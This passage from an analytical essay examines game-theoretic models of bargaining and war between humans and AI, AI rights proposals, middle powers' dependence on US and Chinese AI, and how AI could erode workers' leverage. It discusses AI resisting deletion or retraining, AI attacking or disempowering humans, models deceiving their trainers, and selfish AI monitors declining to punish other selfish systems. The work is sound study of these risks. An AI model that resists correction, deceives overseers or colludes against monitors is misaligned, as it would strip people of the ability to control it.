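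Some of the things humans and AI would bargain over also affect who is stronger. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a right for AI to improve itself. An AI that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later dispute, and humans who allow even a little self-improvement weaken theirs. Bargaining over the Golan Heights raises the same problem, because holding that high ground gives a military advantage.

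Goldstein also thinks a war between humans and AI would be hard to limit. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have built up this trust around shared limits, such as sparing civilians or not crossing a border. AI may have no civilians to spare, and its data centres may be inside human cities. However, data centres and power stations are physical targets, so the two sides might still agree to leave some of them alone.

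His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow, political rights for AI, and perhaps its own territory, such as Antarctica. All would have to be in place before AI became much stronger than humans.

The best-supported part of this argument is that AI has been growing more capable, but nobody knows how much that growth would improve its chances in a war. Goldstein also limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict, and compares them to people stepping on anthills. His argument therefore covers only how a war might start while the gap is still moderate.

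### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a way to make peace more attractive. They start from the present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a misaligned AI, and the AI has good reason to resist. "Attack" in their model includes deletion and retraining by humans, as well as anything the AI might do to stop humans from pursuing their goals. They use these illustrative payoffs:

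| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans don't attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have had if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects humans to delete it. The AI would find a promise not to delete it hard to believe, since humans might change their minds as it improved. A contract not to fight would be useless, because the winner of a fight could destroy any court that might enforce it.

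Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest letting AI make small, ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing power to use as it liked. A court could enforce a deal of that size, and both sides would gain from it. The AI would also need the right to sue people who harmed it and the right to own property, since otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. Companies already have all these rights. The rights would also give the AI something to lose, and so a reason to avoid fines and other penalties.

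The proposal works if future trade makes peace worth more than a surprise attack. Suppose trade is worth 300 a year to each side, and each side values each year nine-tenths as much as the year before. The trade is then worth 300 / (1 − 0.9) = 3,000 in total, which raises the value of mutual peace from 3,000 to 6,000, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack. But if one side is going to attack, the other still does better by attacking too, so each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

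If trade with humans is worth only 100 a year to the AI, peace is worth 4,000 to it, and it gains more by attacking. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty, because a more capable AI may have less and less to gain from what humans can sell it.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and set aside the most powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in destroying them. They expect most AI to remain below that level in the short and medium term. They also cite research finding that trading partners fight each other less. But that research is about states that could hurt each other, and trade doesn't always prevent war even between such states. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

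### When exchange is enough

Mohseni asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. The answer depends mainly on three quantities:

- Independence is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing alone and 1 if it doesn't need humans at all.
- The cost humans can impose is the loss they could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help.
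- The needed share is the fraction of all resources that humans must have to be as well off as before AI.

Before AI, humans had everything. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, they need only a quarter. (Humans also need some minimum share to keep working for the AI, which this example assumes is smaller than a quarter.)

Suppose an AI that cares nothing for humans could produce 100 units of whatever it values if it had all the resources and full human help. If it leaves humans a quarter of the resources and they keep working, it produces 75. Its independence is the fraction of the 100 units it could produce by taking everything and working alone. If its independence is 0.6, it would produce only 60 alone, so it gains by sharing. If its independence is 0.9, it would produce 90 alone, so it won't leave humans a quarter. Some bargain leaves both sides better off than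 they would be without each other when independence is below 0.75, but not when it is above.

Greater capability alone doesn't change this limit. An AI ten times as productive would compare 750 with 600 or 900 and make the same choices. In this part of the model, an extreme gap is dangerous only if the AI also becomes independent or has more power to set the terms.

Above the limit, humans can get their quarter only if they can also threaten to damage the AI's output. The AI will accept a bargain that gives them enough if

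needed share < (1 − independence) + cost humans can impose.

| AI's independence | Most the AI would give up for human help | Damage humans must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% of resources | None |
| 0.70 | 30% | None |
| 0.90 | 10% | More than 15% of output |
| 1.00 | Nothing | More than 25% of output |

A threat that gives humans enough leverage today may soon be too small as the AI economy grows. If humans could destroy 30 units of output, that would be 30 per cent of an AI economy producing 100 units, but only 3 per cent of one producing 1,000. To keep the same leverage, humans would need to be able to destroy ten times as much.

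Mohseni recommends preserving the ability to inflict losses on AI. This is risky advice, because an AI held back only by threats would be better off without humans, and so has a reason to disarm or eliminate them. The model treats the size of the threat as fixed and leaves out attempts to remove it. Humans could make themselves less safe by keeping such threats, as a weak state can by keeping a few weapons that are expensive to guard against.

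### Why a possible bargain may still be a bad one

Even when a good bargain is possible, humans may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only what it must. Suppose humans need 5 per cent of resources to keep working and would have even less if bargaining failed. The AI could then offer them only 5 per cent. Under Mohseni's formula, human welfare would fall to about 29 per cent of its level before AI, even if the AI could produce only half as much without humans.

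Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Exchange could have left humans better off than before AI in 62 per cent of them, but because of the AI's bargaining power it did so in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for each quantity, so they are not estimates of how likely a good outcome is.

Humans can also undercut each other. If several similar groups could all supply what the AI needs, it can bargain each of them down to what that group would get without a deal. A group that controls something scarce does better. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5 per cent of people who control the chips stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92, even if it cares nothing for them. The other 95 per cent need the AI to be strongly aligned to be better off when its independence is only 0.5. But the example also assumes that this majority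 has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Without those assumptions, the majority would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5 either.

### How much the AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from humans, it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures alignment on a scale from 0, where the AI values only its own goal, to 1, where it values only human welfare. At 0.8, the AI values a unit of human welfare four times as much as a unit of its own output.

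Let k be what a fully independent AI could produce with all the resources, and let h be the share humans need. Leaving humans that share costs the AI k × h. In Mohseni's units, human welfare before AI was about 0.63, so alignment must be greater than

k × h / (k × h + 0.63).

With h at a quarter, the bound rises quickly:

| AI's capability (k) | Output it gives up | Alignment must exceed |
|---|---|---|
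| 10 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.997 |

If an AI becomes ten times as capable, it gives up ten times as much by sparing humans, so it has to care about them ten times as much to still spare them. The exact figures depend on how one measures the AI's output against human welfare, so only the trend is meaningful.

The upward trend in the bound depends on the assumption that the AI's goals can never be satisfied. As the AI's capability grows, an extra unit of resources must become increasingly valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans. If technology reduces human needs as fast as it increases AI output, the bound stops rising. For example, with capability at 100 and a needed share of 2.5 per cent, the AI gives up 2.5 units, the same as when its capability was 10, and the bound is again 0.80.

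Alignment would also have to last. An AI that gives a quarter of its resources to humans has less left for growth than one that keeps everything. If AI systems spread in proportion to what they keep, the selfish ones take over unless punishment takes more than a quarter of their resources on average. Suppose monitors catch 80 per cent of selfish systems and take half of what each one has. The average loss is 40 per cent, which is enough to prevent a takeover. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and selfish monitors don't punish other selfish systems, the average loss shrinks as selfishness spreads. Once more than 37.5 per cent of the population is selfish, the loss falls below a quarter and the selfish systems take over. Developers may be able to prevent this, since they choose which systems to copy and retire.

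### Barnett: a powerless group is not worth attacking

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports legal rights for AI and is more optimistic about what happens when AI no longer needs humans. In comments under the post, he argues that harming humans will become easier for AI but also less useful, because humans will no longer be able to get in its way. He adds that people today seldom have reason to fight hunter-gatherers, but might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

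This argument deals with fear as a motive for attack, and the Sentinelese fit it well. But a stronger group may also want something the weaker one has. Britain had little to fear from the Great Andamanese but wanted some of their land. Whether AI would leave humans alone therefore depends on whether it could get enough land, energy and materials elsewhere. Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing if it could. If it couldn't, AI might still not need to attack humans, since it could outbid them for what they need.

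Barnett considers a similar objection, that AI might treat humans as humans treat wild animals, which often die when people clear forests. He replies that humans can negotiate agreements and may improve their own abilities. But being able to negotiate didn't save the Moriori. He also suggests that AI systems might protect weaker groups because each expects newer systems to overtake it one day. That gives them a selfish reason for restraint only if they expect those newer systems to follow the precedent.

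A critic replied to Barnett that a bargain could amount to extortion. As humans had less to offer and could do less damage, the terms would get worse, until the AI was offering them a painless death if they didn't resist. That would still technically be a bargain, because the alternative would be a painful death. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that even extortion would leave humans better off than if AI had never existed, but he admitted he hadn't fully defended this claim. He would need to rule out a possibility in Mohseni's model, where total wealth grows but the weaker side's share shrinks even faster.

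### Smith: comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. As Mohseni explains, the argument depends on AI being in limited supply. An AI that spends an hour on one task can't spend it on another, so it may gain by paying humans to do the less valuable work.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, and a person can write one report or cook five meals. If they trade one report for each meal, the person can get five reports for an hour of cooking instead of spending the hour writing one. The AI gets each meal by writing a report, which takes it half as long as cooking the meal would.

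But the person also uses food, land and energy. Suppose the resources that keep the person alive for that hour could instead power enough computing to write 20 reports. If the AI cooked the five meals itself, it would write 10 fewer reports, so the person's work is worth at most 10 reports to it. If it can take the resources, it gains more by letting the person starve. Smith himself makes an exception for this case, where energy can be turned into more AI.

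Under comparative advantage, human work could still have some value, but that value might not cover what a human needs to live. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An extra horse could still have done some work, but often not enough to pay for its feed. Humans are in a better position than horses as long as they own the land and the law protects their ownership.

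Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep trade between humans and AI worthwhile long after AI surpasses humans at every task. This is possible if computing stays scarce, or if AI can't easily take or buy up the resources humans need to live.

### Would a vast economy make humans cheap to spare?

One argument that AI would spare humans is that it could make the economy so large that they would need only a tiny part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, disputed this in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would lose almost nothing by letting it through. Yudkowsky compares this with asking a man who has $170 billion for $77. Being able to afford it easily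 doesn't give the man a reason to pay.

Whether the small loss from sparing humans makes an AI more likely to spare them depends on its goals. Suppose humans need resources that the AI could use to produce 2.5 more units of output. Sparing them loses it 2.5 units whether its total output is 10 units or 10 billion. If the AI values every unit equally, sparing humans doesn't become more attractive as the economy grows. But if each extra unit matters less to the AI the more it has, the loss eventually becomes trivial, and an AI that cared only slightly about humans would spare them.

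India cares a little about the Sentinelese, or at least its laws and officials protect them as if it did. Its treatment of them shows that a little concern can be enough to protect a weaker group when restraint requires almost no sacrifice. Yudkowsky's answer therefore holds up against the view that an indifferent AI would spare humans because doing so would take few resources, but it is much weaker if AI is expected to have even a little concern for humans and goals that it can mostly satisfy.

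Humans might still lose control of an AI with limited goals. Mohseni adds that if people value being able to correct the AI as well as being rich, it must care about them to some extent for them to have both. An indifferent AI would keep humans comfortable but take away their ability to correct it, because correction might stop it from reaching its goal.

### Hanson: relying on law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 post that shared law matters more than shared values. Mohseni explains that if humans and AI accept the same law, humans could live on income from what they own, as retired people do. This could work well even for people whose labour was worthless. If humans owned 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would have ten times today's total wealth.

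The argument that far more capable AI systems would respect human property is strongest if they need property law to deal with each other, because taking human property might weaken the rules that protect their own. But people have often kept strong property rights among themselves while denying them to others. American settlers respected each other's land titles and still took Cherokee land. The law protects the Amish much better than it protected the Cherokee, but the society that enforces it accepts the Amish way of life.

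Mohseni asks who would enforce the law on an AI stronger than any human government. Another AI could do it, but humans would then depend on that AI's goals. Developers could try to build respect for the law into the AI itself, but that is a form of alignment. If Hanson is right, it might be an easier form to achieve, because the AI would have to respect humans' rights even when it could get away with violating them, but wouldn't have to love humans or share their values.

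### Which premises have evidence behind them?

The premise that AI can have goals its developers didn't intend has the best support. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived people or hid their aims from their trainers. These show that the behaviour is possible, but in some of them researchers deliberately gave the model a goal or set up a conflict, so they don't show how common the behaviour would be in other settings.

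There is much less evidence that AI will have goals it can never satisfy. The main argument is the theoretical one that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Salib and Goldstein also cite a test in which several AI systems sought power in text adventure games, but the usefulness of power in a game is weak evidence of how much an AI would want once it had most of the world's resources. Mohseni's results depend heavily on this premise. About 42 per cent of the 16,384 combinations require alignment of 0.9 or more with the premise, but none do if the value of the AI's output doesn't grow with its capability.

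History and biology give some support to the idea that a weaker partner is in danger once the stronger one no longer needs it. One example is the Bandanese, whom the Dutch East India Company could replace with slaves. Mohseni's biological example is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Other cells have kept their mitochondria for more than a billion years because they still need them. The Sentinelese are a counterexample, since they have survived even though more powerful groups don't need them.

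The premise that AI will become independent of humans is still a forecast. AI now does a lot of work that used to need skilled people, but people still build and maintain the chip factories, power stations and data centres it depends on. Robots might take over that work, or new tasks might keep appearing that only humans can do. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of what it needs still depends on human work. If that dependence fell quickly, humans would lose leverage even if AI remained peaceful.

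## Countries and people without their own AI

AI hasn't yet given any state a decisive strategic advantage, and people still build and run it. But smaller gaps already exist. Most countries rely on models and chips that a few other countries control, and inside each country a few people own AI companies while many others could lose work to AI.

### The gap between countries

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests of AI models into one score. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven months on average.

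Recent reports disagree about whether China's lag behind the United States in AI is shrinking or growing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips. Both could be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. In 2026, for example, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by eight points on Epoch AI's index, which is about 5 per cent of a leading model's score but a lag of four months.

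The gap in computing is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have ended up. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives an earlier estimate for clusters of AI chips and a count of notable models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has newer model counts from the South Korean government.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
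|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 (October 2026 estimate) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Europe 3 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 |

Other countries control even less computing power than the table suggests, because some of the data centres they host belong to five American companies. Those companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

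China has kept within months of the United States in AI with about a seventh of its computing power, partly by using American technology. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore separates what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States. If American companies stopped the smuggling and distillation, the lag might grow even if Chinese researchers worked as well as before.

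### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

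The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says the government asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but according to a Carnegie Endowment study, the government barred a public release.

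Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that American officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies, who were "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy". If Leicht is right, this was closer to neglect than compellence, because Washington wanted nothing from the countries it cut off. Such neglect is dangerous for a country that relies on something the stronger side can withdraw.

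The order was unusual in its reach, but governments and companies had withheld AI before. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including allies such as Poland and Portugal, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep a new model out of the European Union because the rules there were unclear. Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker states during a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

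A country that is behind in AI can sometimes retaliate by withholding something its rival needs. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronics and weapons. It suspended most of them a few weeks later as part of a deal in which the United States suspended some of its export restrictions. Few other countries have a near-monopoly on something so important to the United States.

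### Bargaining with both sides

Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people, has tried to work with both AI powers. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reports that in 2026 Kazakhstan signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

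These gains may owe more to Kazakhstan's resources than to its diplomacy. The country has minerals needed for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres, and Chinese investment reached its record before Kazakhstan joined either group. A deal worth "up to" $10 billion may also end up much smaller.

The US State Department has since said that countries can't be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in a rival initiative. A simple example shows what Kazakhstan could lose if it had to choose. Suppose AI from either supplier is worth 10 to a country, and each supplier gains 4 in influence by having that country as a customer. A monopolist could charge almost 10. Two competing suppliers would bid the price down to zero and might even pay the country up to 4. But if the country must commit to one supplier and switching is hard, the winner can raise its price later.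 An exclusive bloc can therefore offer generous terms to recruit members and worsen them after they join.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a trade-off for middle powers, which are countries with considerable wealth or industry but much less power than the United States or China. A middle power that sides with one of the two gets advanced technology quickly and avoids the expense of developing it. But it has few options if that superpower changes its priorities, and it may have to accept the superpower's standards and values. Siding with a superpower may still be the best choice for a country with a dangerous neighbour.

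### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, bases its advice on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best AI is than open or cheap alternatives. These two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
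| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the premium is small, a country can get nearly the best AI from several suppliers, so its results depend mostly on how well its companies and public services use it. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think middle powers can compete and even lead in adoption. Faster AI progress makes slow adoption more damaging. If the premium is large, a country also needs someone to give it access to the best AI.

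The middle powers are weakest in Chokepoint World, where one company or a small group develops systems that others can't easily copy and learns to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to keep the best models for itself and a few trusted partners. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June cut-off as an early sign of this world.

Their advice for almost every scenario is to control something the AI industry needs. Taiwan is the best example. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a country that owns a chokepoint isn't always free to use it. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China.

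Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers could also host data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in AI companies, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. The last idea has a serious weakness, because losing foreign customers hurts the AI company, but that didn't stop the government from ordering a cut-off in June. Heavy use also weakens the customer's bargaining position, since a country whose hospitals and tax offices run on one foreign model would lose more in a cut-off than a country that barely uses it.

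The economist Cristina Caffarra makes a similar objection to European plans for partnership with American AI companies, arguing in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that they would lead to further capture. This seems right where Europe would be offering subsidies, permits and industrial data that it couldn't later take back. It is less convincing for a supplier like ASML, which can stop servicing its machines.

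### Acting together

The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a dilemma between dependence and weakness. A country that avoids foreign AI to stay independent may fall further behind in its economy, science and military. To avoid both, the paper proposes that several countries pool their computing power and build their own leading models.

Brookings also favours pooling, but would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where the buyer may insist on a supplier under a friendly legal system even if a Chinese product is cheaper. It thinks no middle power can match the United States or China, and doesn't recommend copying general models that are available cheaply. It proposes that a coalition starting with Japan, South Korea and Europe share large training runs, data centres and testing, while each member keeps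 control of how it uses the results.

Money is one obstacle. Brookings estimates that the effort would require several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion from investors. The total, about $35 billion, is 5 per cent of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone.

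Brookings would rather have governments support the coalition by buying its products. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to the coalition's products, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, twice the public money for the data centres. Companies could then borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft sales. Gaia-X, an earlier European attempt to build shared cloud services, never produced a competitor to the American companies. It had little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for delivering a product.

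Such a coalition would still depend on the United States for a long time. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings would build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington could attach conditions to such chips or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. Brookings notes that American companies also need Japanese, Korean and European equipment, but advises against threatening to withhold it. The Carnegie paper is more favorable to using that dependence as leverage. This approach seems better suited to a world in which the United States is already restricting access, but threatening too early could provoke the restrictions.

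### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A company running one in June could have carried on as usual, because nobody in Washington can switch off a downloaded copy. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail closed ones by only about four months. For countries without their own AI, open-weight models are the main reason the gap in models hasn't become as wide as the gap in computing power.

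Open models matter most where money is short. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. Small models have also become much better. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, gets comparable results on several tests. A university or small company could run it without a giant data centre.

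But a free model still needs chips, electricity and people who can adapt it. Its developer also decides whether to release the next version. Chatham House points out that middle powers depend on foreign providers of data and computing power, and a free model doesn't change that. If Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, an American crackdown on it could slow the development of open models used by African and European companies that took no part in it. A lag of four months would also matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development.

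### Why states and economies have needed people

Having the best AI wouldn't necessarily make a country's people more powerful. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the second party in the bargain is whoever controls it. That could be a government or a few companies, with most of the population on the weaker side.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people get much of their influence from being needed. Employers have to pay them, or they will work elsewhere. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and police. A government that treats people badly enough therefore risks strikes, tax evasion or soldiers who refuse to fire. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

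AI could remove these limits one at a time, without anyone planning it. A company replaces some staff with AI because its competitors have. The government then gets less of its revenue from taxes on wages and more from AI companies, so it listens to those companies more. The companies use their money to influence laws, and the new laws make further automation easier. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it, and most people could get richer for much of the process.

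In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare states that get their income from AI with states that get it from oil. A ruler with oil money has less reason to educate people or let them start businesses, because the state doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to give many more rulers, and companies, a source of income that doesn't depend on the population. They want ordinary people to have their own AI tools, and want democratic institutions to become stronger before this happens.

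The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo looked at longer histories in 2011 and did not find that oil caused authoritarian rule. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it still is one. Kuwait's citizens are also rich, but in 2024 the emir dissolved their elected parliament and suspended it for up to four years. Kuwait's case resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. But oil states still need some people to run them, so even the worst cases don't show what a ruler who needed almost nobody would do.

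### Wages if AI can do everything

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. They eventually take over all the work essential to growth, though people may keep some of the rest. Employers will then pay a person no more than a computer would cost to do the same work. If that cost is $20 an hour today and halves every year, the most a worker could earn after five years is about 63 cents an hour. Wages need not fall this way if demand for its other valuable uses keeps computing expensive.

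Even if wages hold up, workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero in Restrepo's model, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing, workers earn half of total income when the economy has 100 units, but only about 1 per cent when it has 10,000.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI masters increasingly complex tasks. If enough harder tasks always remain for people, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, wages collapse once AI reaches it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation pushes people into the remaining jobs faster than companies invest in new equipment for them.

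The decline of American horses and mules suggests how far this could go, and it shows that workers can be replaced without getting worse at their jobs. The number of these animals fell from about 26 million around the First World War to about 3 million in 1960, though horses were as strong as ever.

But horses are a poor guide to what would happen to people afterwards. Horses can't vote or learn another trade, and their owners decide how many of them to breed. The number of horses has also recovered to more than 6 million, mostly because people like riding them, though they depend on their owners' affection and money.

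### Ownership, votes and new jobs

People who own part of the AI economy could do well without wages. Suppose total income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. If total income then grows tenfold and wages fall to 2 per cent of it, owners get 980 and workers get 20, so people who live on wages alone lose two-thirds of their income. But a public fund that owned just 5 per cent of the capital would receive 49 a year, about four-fifths of what all workers earned before.

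Such a fund is easier to create while people still have bargaining power. The richest tenth of American households now own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Ownership protects people only while somebody enforces it, and a government that didn't need its citizens could tax or take what they owned.

Voting may protect people whose labor is no longer needed better than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them for a war. People can evidently keep or gain influence without being useful to an employer or an army. But a vote works only if officials and soldiers obey the winner. If machines did most of the work of officials and soldiers, a leader who lost an election would need far fewer people to help him stay in power.

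New jobs may also appear. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. This is good evidence that past machines left people plenty to do, but weaker evidence about AI that could learn a new job as fast as a person could. Some work may remain because customers want a human to do it. Mohseni cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. That could keep nurses and musicians in work, but probably not accountants.

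In 2025, researchers at Yale and Brookings found no clear disruption of the American labour market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use with official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employers may have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The studies mostly cover AI that answered questions, and AI that can carry out long tasks by itself may affect jobs differently.

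### Refusing AI

Someone may be free to refuse AI but unable to live well if they do. No law makes a translator use it, for example. Suppose she earns $200 a day by translating 2,000 words at 10 cents each. Her competitors start correcting AI translations instead, at 6,000 words a day, and the price falls to 4 cents a word. They now earn $240 a day, but she earns $80 if she carries on as before, unless she can find customers who will pay extra for work done without AI.

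Employees may not even be formally free to refuse AI. In 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who hadn't started using its AI coding tools and had no good reason not to. The Amish have churches, relatives and businesses that share their rules, but most people who refuse on their own have to find that support elsewhere.

People who refuse to use AI can still be affected by other people's use of it. A bank may use it to assess their loan applications, and a police force may use it to watch their streets.

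The European Union's data protection law gives some protection against this. Article 22 lets people avoid decisions that a computer makes alone if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. Such decisions are still allowed if a law authorises them. They are also allowed if they are necessary for a contract or the person has agreed to them, but the person can then contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025.

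American protection is weaker. The White House's nonbinding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* said people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate" and deal with a human instead. From January 2027, California will require many businesses that use automated systems for important decisions, such as those about housing or jobs, to let people opt out. Exceptions include one for businesses that let people appeal to a human.

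A Spanish law of December 2025 comes closer to a right to deal with a person, since it lets customers of large companies ask for one when they seek help. None of these laws gives anyone a general right to a human doctor or teacher, or to a job done without AI. Even where the law promises a human, the promise may not help much if a company employs only a few and the wait is long.
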